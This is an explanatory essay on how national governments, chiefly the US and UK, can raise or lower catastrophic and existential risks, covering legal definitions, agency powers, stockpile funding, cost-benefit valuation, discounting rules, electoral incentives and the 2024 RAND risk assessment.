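# How national governments can raise or lower existential and catastrophic risk

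## What a national government controls, and which risks are meant

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Global catastrophic risk is the wider risk of an event that would seriously harm or set back civilization worldwide, whether or not civilization could recover. The most commonly discussed hazards are nuclear war, pandemics (natural or engineered), advanced artificial intelligence, asteroid or comet impacts, supervolcanic eruptions, and abrupt climate change.

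National governments have some influence over all of these risks. They own the world's nuclear weapons, pay for much of the research on dangerous germs, decide which products companies may sell, and buy products that have almost no private market, such as smallpox vaccine. These powers can raise a risk as well as lower it. Most of them work slowly, through laws, budgets and departments set up for other purposes.

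### Definitions in philosophy and in law

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either destroy intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail" its potential. Bostrom wrote that a world war fought with conventional weapons would be horrible but that people could eventually rebuild, so it falls outside the definition.

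The US Congress used different definitions in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which it enacted in December 2022 as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defence policy. This added both terms to Title 6 of the U.S. Code, which covers domestic security. Under the Act, only the potential for an outcome "that would result in human extinction" is an existential risk. A global catastrophic risk is the risk of events serious enough "to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale".

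Philosophers have criticized the extinction-only definition as both too broad and too narrow. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will inevitably die out, so only premature extinction can be the worry, and that evolving into a successor species would not in itself be a disaster. The definition also leaves out cases that seem about as bad, such as a nuclear war after which advanced civilization never re-emerges, a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world, or a change of climate that permanently and massively cuts the number of people the Earth can support. Greaves therefore explores definitions that count any event roughly as bad as premature extinction, but people disagree about how bad extinction would be. Those who add up the welfare of everyone who will ever live would consider it an enormous loss, while those who give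 strong priority to reducing suffering may not. Officials can apply the legal definition without taking a side in this disagreement, which is an advantage in a statute.

The narrow wording probably matters less than it seems to, because a war from which civilization never recovered would still be a global catastrophe under Title 6, and the law covers both categories together. But the legal terms don't distinguish a disaster that takes fifty years to repair from one that is never repaired, and much of the academic case for giving existential risk priority depends on that difference. Congress also added a third term, "global catastrophic and existential threats", with a lower threshold. The systemic failure of critical infrastructure is enough to meet it, so a disaster confined to the United States could arguably qualify. The examples attached to that term cover the hazards listed above, though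 AI is included only implicitly, under emerging technologies.

### Which offices hold the means

Under the same law, the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) must assess these risks together with other senior officials. The U.S. Code lists these officials in sixteen entries, from the Joint Chiefs of Staff to the Geological Survey. Their ordinary duties mostly determine which hazards each one covers, as Congress did not assign them.

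| Hazard | Main US offices | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | President; Departments of Defense, Energy and State | Order or withhold use, set alert levels, build warheads, negotiate limits |
| Pandemics | Department of Health and Human Services and its agencies | Track disease, fund and approve vaccines, hold stockpiles, set laboratory rules |
| Advanced AI | No single office; Departments of Commerce and Defense, White House science office | Set standards, control chip exports, attach conditions to purchases |
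| Asteroids and comets | NASA, with FEMA for the aftermath | Find and track objects, develop ways to deflect them |
| Supervolcanoes | Geological Survey, with FEMA for the aftermath | Monitor and warn; nobody has a proven way to stop an eruption |
| Abrupt climate change | Environmental Protection Agency; Departments of Energy and Commerce | Limit emissions, fund energy research, observe oceans and atmosphere |

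FEMA shares the lead on the assessment but controls almost nothing in the right-hand column until a disaster is under way. AI is different again because private companies build the systems, and the government mostly has to influence them through new laws or through what it buys.

Government offices that have the power to act may still not use it. Researchers at the University of Cambridge argued that political systems give policy-makers too little incentive to think about emerging or long-term problems, and that civil services often lack technical expertise and are slow to take up new issues. They rated Britain ahead of its peers on risk assessment and foresight, but thought that it too needed new approaches.

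### Four routes, and how to compare them

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), describe three layers of defence. Prevention lowers the chance that a catastrophe starts. Response keeps one that has started from reaching global scale. Resilience lowers the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone or rules out recovery. For an engineered pandemic, these would be something like laboratory security, then vaccines and quarantine, then isolated communities with years of stored food. The chance of extinction from a given hazard is the product of three failures:

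P(extinction) = P(it starts) × P(it goes global, if it starts) × P(no recovery, if it goes global)

Leverage is the change in the probability or severity of a catastrophe per unit of effort, whether in money, staff time or political capital. To compare options using the formula, suppose for illustration that the three factors are 10%, 20% and 5%, which multiply to 0.1%. Halving any one factor halves the total, whatever that factor's size, as the EA Forum's *Defense in depth* explains in general form. So if a billion dollars could either halve the last factor or cut the first by a tenth, spending it on resilience would lower the chance of extinction five times as much.

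The answer can change with the goal. In the same example, the chance of a global catastrophe, recoverable or not, is 2%. Spending on resilience does not change that figure, while the weaker preventive measure lowers it to 1.8%. A government that thinks mainly of its living citizens will want prevention and response, while one that gives great weight to future generations has more reason to pay for resilience.

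Nobody knows the real factors nearly this precisely, so in practice leverage can only be ranked roughly. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite published probabilities from 0.00003% to 5% for different scenarios of irreversible collapse. They advise putting substantial money into all three layers in most cases.

The best way to prevent a catastrophe depends on the source of the hazard. For asteroids it is detection, for accidents in laboratories or weapons systems it is safety rules and fail-safe design, and for terrorism it is police work and limits on access to dangerous information. Wars and carbon emissions involve very large numbers of people, so preventing harm from them requires agreements between countries. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also observe that those who create a risk often have the most leverage over it. This suggests a fourth route, though they would class it as prevention: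 a government can stop causing the risk itself. State weapons programmes are the clearest example. It makes sense to treat this route separately because the government needs no new science and no authority over anyone else to take it. The obstacle is usually that the government believes the dangerous activity protects the country.

### From statute to warehouse

Whichever route a government takes, it has to carry out its decisions. In the United States this takes roughly four steps, any of which can fail. Congress passes a statute that gives an official a duty or a power. Congress separately provides money. An agency turns the money into staff, contracts and rules. Finally, someone delivers a vaccine or inspects a laboratory.

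The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of authorization. Enabling laws create a programme and set guidelines for it, while authorizations of appropriations give the spending committees guidance on how much money lawmakers have in mind. Neither supplies money; only an appropriation does, usually for one year. House and Senate rules may block an appropriation that lacks a current authorization, but Congress has often waived them. The office counted 1,447 authorizations of appropriations that had expired before the start of 2026, and linked 512 of them to $494 billion of appropriations for that year.

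Smallpox vaccine is a good example because most of the chain has worked. The vaccine is kept in the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of emergency drugs, vaccines and medical supplies. *The Strategic National Stockpile* (Kuiken and Gottron, 2023), a Congressional Research Service study, traces the reserve to a 1999 instruction from Congress to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Congress gave it its present name and mission in 2002, after the terrorist and anthrax attacks of 2001. The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* requires the Secretary of Health and Human Services to maintain the stockpile and ensure that it includes enough smallpox vaccine for the country's needs, but lets the Secretary decide how much is enough.

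The amount authorized for the stockpile has been a poor guide to its actual funding. The statute at first authorized $610 million for fiscal year 2022, and Congress appropriated $845 million. In December 2022 Congress raised the authorized amount to $750 million for both 2022 and 2023, and in the same act appropriated $965 million for 2023. According to *Twenty years of PAHPA modernization through reauthorization* (Reiling, 2026), the broader pandemic preparedness law's authorization lapsed at the end of 2023. The stockpile still received $980 million for 2025.

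The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the part of the health department that runs the stockpile, estimates that the stockpile needs $8.2 billion for 2025 to 2029. It will get about $4.0 billion if funding stays at the level the president proposed for 2026. Both figures come from ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026), which also states that appropriations have never met all the requirements. Agencies have an incentive to overestimate their needs, and this estimate ignores competing priorities. But ASPR had already lowered its figures for several products, including a smallpox vaccine, because earlier ones exceeded what Congress had historically provided or what manufacturers could make.

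The executive may also withhold money that the legislature has appropriated. In one recent case, CIDRAP's *Quick takes* reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio told lawmakers he wanted to resolve a dispute over $600 million that Congress had appropriated for Gavi, the international vaccine group. Congress tries to keep appropriated money going to its intended purpose by imposing reporting requirements. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* for 2027 continues a long-standing requirement that each agency file an operating plan within 45 days of the bill's enactment. The committee also expects a detailed justification before an agency moves money between programmes.

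Once funded, the agencies must choose threats and countermeasures before they can stockpile anything. The Secretary of Homeland Security determines which biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear agents pose a material threat to the population. The health department, advised by an interagency group, judges which of them call for a drug or vaccine. An office within ASPR then pays companies to finish developing a product and buys the first supplies, sometimes before regulators have approved it. The U.S. Code normally bars payment under these contracts until the company delivers. However, the health secretary can advance up to a tenth of the price, and a contract may also allow payments of 5% of the price for each milestone the company meets, up to half the price. Payment on delivery protects taxpayers but leaves the risk with a company that may have only one customer. Milestone payments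 shift part of that risk to the government.

Later the stockpile's own budget has to take over the costs, including replacing doses as they expire. For JYNNEOS, a newer smallpox vaccine, ASPR plans this handover for 2027 and expects to need $120 million a year. It warns that products without a commercial market may disappear if such handovers are not funded, and the government would lose what it spent developing them.

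The warehouses are in undisclosed places around the country. Kuiken and Gottron report that ready-packed containers, which hold less than 5% of the stockpile's contents, can reach any part of the United States within 12 hours of a decision to send them. Stock that vendors hold for the government takes 24 to 36 hours. A state or local health authority normally makes the request and the federal health department decides. Neither step requires a formal declaration of emergency. After delivery, the state is responsible for storing and distributing the supplies.

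The stockpile has enough smallpox vaccine for a nationwide vaccination campaign, but the same managers, working under the same statute, have a much worse record on masks. The response to the 2009 influenza pandemic used up the stockpile's respirators and other protective equipment, and the health department repeatedly chose to buy other things instead of replacing them. Between 2015 and 2021, about three-quarters of its spending commitments on medical countermeasures, excluding COVID-19, went to smallpox and anthrax. The interagency group also failed to carry out the legally required annual reviews for 2017, 2018 and 2019, which would have informed purchases for 2020 to 2022. Kuiken and Gottron caution that even a fully restocked reserve would probably have run short in the COVID-19 pandemic, since its managers had never planned to supply the whole country through a long emergency.

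### Presidents and parliaments

How easily a government can repair such a failure depends partly on its constitution. In a presidential system, voters choose the executive and the legislature separately. A US president cannot introduce a bill, and the president's party may control neither chamber of Congress. Most bills need a majority in the House of Representatives and, in practice, 60 of 100 votes in the Senate to end debate. The president can veto a bill that passes, and Congress can override the veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

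In a parliamentary system the executive comes from the legislature. A British prime minister holds office because most members of the House of Commons support the government, and ministers control most of the Commons timetable. The House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year but cannot block them. A government with a solid majority can therefore expect to pass nearly all of its programme, and the Commons almost never refuses it money. A British plan to stockpile vaccine is more likely to fail in an argument between the health department and the Treasury than in a parliamentary vote.

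In an acute emergency the difference almost disappears. British ministers introduced the Coronavirus Bill on 19 March 2020, and it became law on 25 March. Two days later the United States enacted a relief law that also added protective equipment to the stockpile statute. The difference is clearer in ordinary years, when a preventive measure faces little opposition but has no deadline. Reiling was still arguing for renewal of the American preparedness law in March 2026, more than two years after its authorization had lapsed.

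How quickly a British government can legislate depends on its majority. Theresa May's government, which had no majority after the 2017 election, lost its main Brexit vote in January 2019 by 230 votes. In Finland, where several parties usually govern together, ministers have to settle much of the bargaining among themselves before a bill reaches parliament. If a British government quickly passes a law to reduce a risk, its successor is just as free to repeal it, whereas an American statute is hard to repeal for the same reasons it was hard to pass.

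## How much governments should spend on prevention, and why they may spend less

Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. A transport department considering a crash barrier estimates how many deaths the barrier would prevent, multiplies that number by the value of a statistical life, and compares the result with the barrier's cost. The value comes from what people will pay for a little more safety, or from the extra wages they demand for dangerous work. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,200 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $12 million to prevent one expected death, and that sum is the value of a statistical life.

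Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply this method to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They conclude that the United States should spend much more on prevention, even if future generations count for nothing. Longtermists, who are particularly concerned with humanity's long-run future, make a better-known case for such spending, based on the enormous number of people who would never live if humanity died out. Shulman and Thornley think a democratic government cannot act on that case, because many voters reject its premise and a government that accepted it would have to demand extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in the chance of extinction.

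### The cost-benefit case

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, a much higher threshold than the one in US law. They take their probabilities mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord, who in 2020 put the risk over the next hundred years at 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from an engineered pandemic, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17% a century, which at a constant rate is about 1.85% a decade. An average American would then have roughly a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

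They then estimate the cost of a package of preventive measures. The largest item is the pandemic programme in President Biden's 2023 budget request, at $88.2 billion over five years, which they double to cover a decade. A national network to detect new pathogens in waterways and wastewater would add about $122 billion. They allow up to $10 billion each for nuclear risk and for AI safety and governance. The total is about $320 billion, which they raise to $400 billion to be safe.

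They assume that the package would lower the risk over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. A catastrophe that kills 5 billion of at most 9 billion people gives each American at least a 5/9 chance of dying in it. Lowering the global risk by 0.1 points therefore lowers each American's risk by about 0.055 points, which prevents 181,500 expected deaths among 330 million people. At $7 million per death, the bottom of the range that the US Department of Transportation used for 2021, that is worth $1.27 trillion. Economists discount benefits that arrive later, so if the whole benefit arrives after ten years and the discount rate is 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today. About 80% of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive.

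These inputs are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley's best guess is a cut of 0.5 points. Combined with the department's main value of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, that gives a benefit of about $8 trillion, more than twenty times the cost.

### How the answer changes with the risk reduction

Without the refinements, the formula is:

benefit = reduction in probability × population × value of a statistical life

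For a cut of 0.1 points, 330 million people and a value of $12 million, this gives 0.001 × 330,000,000 × $12,000,000, or about $4 trillion. The simple version assumes that the catastrophe would kill everyone, and it ignores delay. In every version the benefit shrinks in proportion to the risk reduction:

| Cut in the decade's risk | Simple formula | $11.8 million per life, 3% discount rate | $7 million per life, 7% discount rate |
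|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | $4.0 trillion | $1.6 trillion | $646 billion |
| 0.01 points | $396 billion | $161 billion | $65 billion |
| 0.001 points | $40 billion | $16 billion | $6.5 billion |

The last two columns use Shulman and Thornley's assumption that the catastrophe kills 5/9 of Americans. A $400 billion package is worth its cost only in the top row, though under the simple formula it falls just short in the second. On the most cautious inputs, it breaks even if it cuts risk by about 0.06 percentage points, roughly a thirtieth of the total risk Shulman and Thornley estimate for the decade. Someone who thought the package half as effective as they assume would reject it on those inputs but accept it on the middle ones.

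Evaluating the package as a whole also obscures large differences between its parts. On the cautious inputs, $10 billion for AI safety pays for itself if it prevents a catastrophe in one decade out of 65,000. The pathogen network costs twelve times as much and would have to prevent a catastrophe in about one decade out of 5,300. The case for the cheaper items therefore holds under much more pessimistic assumptions than the case for the expensive ones.

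Another common method values years of healthy life instead of lives. At $100,000 a year, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth about $412 billion, barely more than the package costs. At $50,000, a figure that American health researchers often cite, the package as a whole would cost more than it is worth. Shulman and Thornley reply that the lower figure has not kept up with prices and incomes since the 1990s, and they believe many of the individual measures would be worth their cost even at that figure.

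### Unreliable probabilities

No event has ever killed 5 billion people, so all of these probabilities are judgements, and they vary widely. One published estimate puts the chance of a US–Russian nuclear war arising from a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis at between 0.02% and 0.5% a year. In one survey of machine learning researchers, the median answer was a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction or something comparably bad, half Ord's figure. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that such researchers' answers in an earlier survey changed implausibly when the questions were worded slightly differently.

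They reply that the estimates need not be accurate, because the risk often only has to exceed some low value. This seems right about the size of the risk. But the assumed reduction in risk matters most in the calculation, and it is the number with the least support. They offer only their judgement that preventing one catastrophe in a thousand is a low bar, and they note that experts disagree about the likely effects of the measures they list for nuclear war.

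Their better answer leaves out unprecedented events. Economists have estimated that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad happens about once a century, the risk is 1% a year, and cutting it by a fifth is worth $32 billion a year. The pandemic measures in the package cost about $30 billion a year, so they would roughly pay for themselves even if nothing worse than COVID-19 could happen. The margin is thin, and "once a century" is an estimate from very few cases. On the other hand, the $16 trillion figure may be too low, because it assumed 625,000 American deaths and the confirmed total later passed 1.2 million. The argument does not justify spending to reduce the risks from AI or nuclear war, for which there is no comparable record.

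### Fat tails

Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that cost-benefit analysis may break down when the worst outcomes are bad enough. A probability distribution has a fat tail if probability falls slowly as outcomes get more extreme. If it falls more slowly than the harm rises, the expected harm is infinite, and society should apparently pay almost anything to reduce the risk.

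A model in *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015), though built for another purpose, shows that the estimated harm from a catastrophe can depend heavily on how much more a lost dollar is assumed to hurt when people are poorer. The number η represents this assumption. A catastrophe leaves society with a random fraction of its previous consumption, and the number β describes the losses (a larger β means smaller ones). The catastrophe multiplies the expected loss of welfare by β / (β − η + 1). For the paper's climate catastrophe, β is 4, so the average loss is 20% of consumption. With η at 2 the multiplier is 1.3, with η at 4 it is 4, and with η at 4.9 it is 40. At 5 it has no finite value. Martin and Pindyck rule out the infinite cases by assumption.

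Economists including William Nordhaus and Pindyck objected to Weitzman that the infinity comes from treating the loss of the last bit of consumption as infinitely bad. People accept small risks of death every day for modest gains, so they evidently do not treat even death as infinitely bad. Weitzman agreed that the loss must have some limit, but pointed out that the answer then depends heavily on where the analyst sets the limit.

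The value of a statistical life sets such a limit. At $12 million each, the lives of all Americans are worth about $4 quadrillion, which is more than a hundred times the country's annual output but still finite. A value taken from small risks probably doesn't apply to the certain death of a whole population, but applying it to a 0.1-point change in risk is a much smaller extrapolation. Weitzman's argument is a good reason to include the worst cases in an analysis, but a government cannot use it to decide how to divide its money, because it would justify unlimited spending on every hazard with a fat enough tail.

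### Several catastrophes at once

Martin and Pindyck's main result is that a government cannot value projects against several catastrophes one at a time. In their simplest example, two disasters are certain to happen at a future date, and each would halve consumption. Society would give up 40% of its consumption to avert one of them. It would give up only 60% to avert both, because paying for the first project makes it poorer, so further sacrifices hurt more. If each project costs 35% of consumption, either one passes a cost-benefit test alone, but society does best by averting only one disaster.

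Their general rule is that benefits add and costs multiply. Write B for the benefit of averting a catastrophe and K for the cost, both measured in welfare. The government should choose the set of projects that maximizes

(1 + sum of the Bs) / (product of the (1 + K)s)

A government that plans to avert one catastrophe should avert a second only if the second project's benefit-cost ratio exceeds 1 plus the benefit of averting the first. In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the ratio only has to exceed 1.

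Martin and Pindyck applied the rule to seven hazards: a "mega-virus", a climate catastrophe, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. Averting each one passed an ordinary cost-benefit test. With η at 2, the best policy was to avert all but the climate catastrophe and earthquakes. With η at 4, it was to avert all but bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes. They call many of the inputs speculative, so these particular lists deserve little confidence. However, the best policy included averting the mega-virus for every combination of assumptions they plotted.

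This problem is serious for very large programmes but small for anything governments are likely to do soon. Martin and Pindyck point out that the ordinary rule works when projects are few and small compared with the economy. Their projects each cost 1% to 4% of consumption for ever, while Shulman and Thornley's entire package would cost a little over 0.1% of US output for ten years. The interaction can also favour spending. In the example with two disasters, society would pay only 33% to avert one if the other did not exist, because it would expect to be richer when disaster struck.

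At today's budgets, overlap between measures against the same hazard probably matters more. In an example from Shulman and Thornley, an engineered pathogen poses a 1% risk, and safer research and a detection network would each halve it. Either measure alone removes 0.5 percentage points, but whichever comes second removes only 0.25. An agency that assesses each measure separately and adds up the results will overstate their combined benefit.

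### What official appraisal rules allow

The US Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office, issues two main sets of instructions, Circular A-4 for regulations and Circular A-94 for spending programmes. Neither binds Congress when it appropriates money.

The 2003 version of Circular A-4 recommends discount rates of 3% and 7%. In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced both with a single rate of 2%, which according to the National Law Review fell gradually to 1.1% for effects in the years 2164 to 2172. According to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4*, the revision also explained when agencies could count effects on the rest of the world. It took effect for proposed rules in March 2024 and for most final rules in January 2025, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft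 and Final Circular A4* (2023). That same January, President Trump ordered that the revision be revoked and the 2003 version reinstated, in Executive Order 14192 (Federal Register, 2025). In April, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025), issued by the budget office's director, restored the 1992 text of the circular for spending programmes, which has a standard rate of 7%.

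The discount rate matters more the later the benefits arrive. A benefit ten years away is worth 1.6 times as much at a 2% rate as at 7%. The ratio is 11 for a benefit fifty years away and about 120 for one a century away. The change does not affect Shulman and Thornley's calculation, which already uses 7% and counts only Americans. But a refuge meant to help survivors rebuild civilization in the next century would look nearly worthless at 7%.

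The 2003 circular does let agencies add a calculation at a lower discount rate when a rule has important effects on later generations. When agencies cannot estimate a benefit, they may work out how large it would have to be to justify the cost, a method that suits catastrophic risk well. Shulman and Thornley also argue that an analysis should include what citizens would pay for moral reasons. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year to protect humanity's long-term future, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year on refuges. The Justice Department set a precedent when it considered what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do.

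Another part of the same executive order may be a greater obstacle. For each new regulation, an agency must identify at least ten to repeal, and it must offset the new costs by removing existing ones. A laboratory safety rule could easily pass a cost-benefit test and still stall because the agency had nothing suitable to repeal. The order exempts rules on military, national security and homeland security functions, and the budget director can exempt others. *Guidance Is Not Enough*, a commentary on the revisions, describes agencies' failure to follow good practice as a major problem that continues whichever version is in force.

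Britain's Treasury sets its rules for appraising public spending in the Green Book, which it set out to revise in 2025. The 2022 edition uses a standard discount rate of 3.5%, which falls in steps for effects more than thirty years away, and a starting rate of 1.5% for effects on health and life. One percentage point of the standard rate allows for unforeseeable risks, including disasters that would wipe out a project's returns. British departments value a prevented death at roughly £2 million. Multiplying that value by 68 million people and by a 0.1 percentage point cut in the risk of extinction makes the cut worth about £136 billion to Britain.

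So the rules in both countries permit a good deal of spending on prevention. But officials apply them to measures someone has already proposed, and the rules do not require anyone to look for new ones.

### The global public good problem

Britain's figure of £136 billion is about a twentieth of the American figure of $4 trillion for the same reduction in global risk, because Britain has fewer people and puts a lower value on each statistical life. Even the United States has only about 4% of the world's population, so any country that counts only its own citizens leaves out most of the people it would protect.

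Economists call the prevention of a global catastrophe a global public good, because every country benefits whether or not it has paid. Each country therefore has a reason to wait for others to pay. Shulman and Thornley describe a measure that costs $1 trillion and cuts the decade's risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious assumptions, it is too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost. The problem explains low spending by small countries better than low spending by the United States, which by their estimates would gain from buying the $400 billion package even if no other country contributed.

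Individuals within a country face the same problem, because someone who campaigns for prevention bears much of the cost but receives a tiny share of the benefit.

### Elections and short terms

Politicians also have to win elections. Shulman and Thornley's estimates put the chance of a global catastrophe during a four-year presidential term at about 0.7%. A president who ignored the risk would almost certainly leave office without a catastrophe happening, and one who cut it by a tenth would have no visible result to show voters.

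Ordinary natural disasters happen often enough for researchers to test how voters respond. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with votes in US counties at the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The study separated relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control, and totaled each over the three years before an election. It controlled for permanent differences between counties and for national swings in each election, so it measured whether the president's party did better in a county when spending there rose.

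Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county increased the party's vote share there by about 0.8 percentage points, or one extra vote for every $27,000 spent. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect, and the data were good enough to rule out an effect as large as that of relief. In line with these incentives, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness between 1985 and 2004. Counties that had supported the president's party also received more relief, but there was no such pattern for preparedness spending.

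Healy and Malhotra compared preparedness spending with later disaster damage. A 1% increase in spending over two election cycles was followed by about 0.1% less damage in the next cycle. Because damage averaged $47 billion a cycle and preparedness spending was tiny by comparison, each extra dollar avoided about $7 of damage within one cycle. When they included later cycles, allowing for interest and for projects gradually wearing out, the estimate rose to about $15. Given the statistical uncertainty, the plausible range is very roughly $3 to $27. They also caution that $15 is an average, and that further projects would probably achieve less if the government had already chosen the most urgent ones. The estimate covers floods, storms and similar disasters, and should not be applied to pandemics or AI.

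Short-sightedness alone does not explain their results. Relief in the final year before an election had about the same effect on votes as relief over three years. Voters ignored preparedness projects even when a president started and finished them within one term, which suggests that longer terms would not help much. Voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals, but not relief spent on shared purposes such as clearing debris.

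Later research suggests that voters do care about prevention. For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% wanted the government to give prevention priority over relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Majorities of Republicans and of people with little trust in government also put prevention first. Respondents then judged imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention helped a governor about three times as much as spending more on relief.

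People may support more spending in surveys than they do when they vote, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. They found eleven general-election referendums on disaster preparedness that state legislatures put to voters between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of general-election referendums from state legislatures on all subjects over a similar period. The sample is small, and some of the votes came soon after a disaster, but the results are evidence against the view that the public refuses to pay for preparedness in advance.

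Both sets of findings can be true if voters like prevention but rarely hear about it. Surveys and ballot papers put the measure in front of them, but a strengthened levee gets little news coverage unless it fails. Politicians may also misjudge their voters. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarizes research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who found that legislators typically believe the public cares more about relief. Healy and Malhotra found tentative evidence that publicity helps governments win votes for prevention. In the late 1990s a federal programme called Project Impact gave selected communities up to $1 million each for preparedness and involved local businesses and residents. From 1996 to 2000, the change in the vote for the Democrats, who held the presidency, was 1.9 points more favourable in those counties than elsewhere,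 though other differences between the counties could explain the gap.

Attention after a disaster can fade quickly. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 30% of residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their top concern.

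## How governments identify and assess catastrophic risks

Academics have supplied most of the probabilities in cost-benefit studies of catastrophe. Governments regularly assess floods, industrial accidents and terrorist attacks, but few have tried to assess dangers to civilization as a whole. The US Congress ordered such an assessment in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. Britain's national risk register, published since 2008, covers some of the same hazards in a very different way.

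### What Congress required

The Secretary of Homeland Security leads the assessment with the head of FEMA. The Secretary must involve the other senior officials listed in the Act, regularly consult experts on each hazard the Act names, and then report to four congressional committees, two in each chamber. The U.S. Code sets a deadline of 23 December 2023 for the first report and requires another every ten years.

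Each report must include expert estimates of the total global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with separate estimates of likelihood and consequences. The Secretary must also analyse the most worrying threats one by one, but Congress required separate estimates for these only "where reasonably feasible and credible", an exemption that does not apply to the total. The report must also list all potential threats, even very unlikely ones, and forecast whether the risk will rise or fall significantly in the next ten years.

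The Act also requires the Secretary to add an annex to each of the federal agencies' joint operational plans for disasters, with a strategy for meeting the population's basic needs after a catastrophe. Planners must assume that much of the country's critical infrastructure has failed, that state and local governments are largely unable to function, and that the armed forces are at war or otherwise unable to help much. These assumptions are unusually severe, since in ordinary American disaster planning states and localities respond first and the federal government supports them.

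FEMA must lead a national exercise to test the strategy within a year of the annex being added, and the Secretary must report to Congress within a year of the exercise. But Congress set no deadline for the annex, so if the department never writes it, the deadline for the exercise never takes effect. This part of the law also gives the Secretary no new authority except to coordinate the assessments and reports, so the Secretary can warn Congress about a dangerous technology but cannot use the Act to restrict it.

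### The 2024 assessment

The department commissioned the assessment from a federally funded research centre that the non-profit RAND runs for it. RAND announced the result in its newsletter *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* on 31 October 2024, ten months after the statutory deadline.

*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed unclassified research on six hazards. For each one, it examined what could cause a catastrophe, what the consequences would be, how the risk might change within ten years, and what could reduce it. Besides deaths, it covered damage to ecosystems, the breakdown of economies and governments, and the loss of basic human capabilities, because a disaster that killed relatively few people could still bring down a society.

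| Hazard | Likelihood | Quality of evidence | Next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervolcanoes | About one supereruption in 15,000 years | Clear evidence of past eruptions; weak on timing and global effects | Little change |
| Asteroids and comets | 300 metres across: one in 100,000 years; 3 km: one in 10 million | Geological record and astronomical observations | Steady or falling |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so | Rising |
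| Pandemics | Natural pandemics becoming more likely | Strong for natural pandemics; little on laboratory accidents or engineered germs | Rising |
| Climate change | 2°C of warming likely; over 4°C less than 1% | Good for near-term temperatures; uncertain for later decades and tipping points | Rising |
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Little data and little rigorous modelling | Apparently rising, by an unknown amount |

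Willis and colleagues concluded that global catastrophic risk had increased in recent years and would probably keep increasing, mainly because of human activities. They thought nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people directly and billions indirectly. They judged it unlikely to cause extinction in their chapter on nuclear war, but left that possibility open in their summary. They were concerned that AI would make other catastrophes more likely and might cause people to lose control of their own future.

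Willis and colleagues chose not to centre their report on probabilities, partly because the evidence is too thin. AI is new, supereruptions are rare, and the processes behind extreme climate change are poorly understood. They doubted that even careful surveys of experts would produce trustworthy figures for the newest risks. They also thought that ranking such different hazards by probability would hide more than it revealed. Instead, they traced how each catastrophe might unfold, which shows where someone could intervene. In their worked example, a severe solar storm, a government could shield electrical equipment, shut down the grid when a warning comes, stockpile the large transformers that take a long time to build, or store food.

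For some hazards, the 30-year figure Congress wanted is easy to calculate. Over 30 years, a yearly chance of 0.0067% gives about a 0.2% chance of a supereruption, and the chance of an impact by a 3-kilometre object is about 0.0003%. No comparable calculation exists for nuclear war or AI, and the report's summary gives no total for all six hazards. The reluctance is understandable, but Congress had asked for expert estimates, which are judgements by definition, so a wide range with reasons would have met the request. It would also have been useful, because without an official range a budget analyst has to borrow a figure from academics or leave the catastrophe out.

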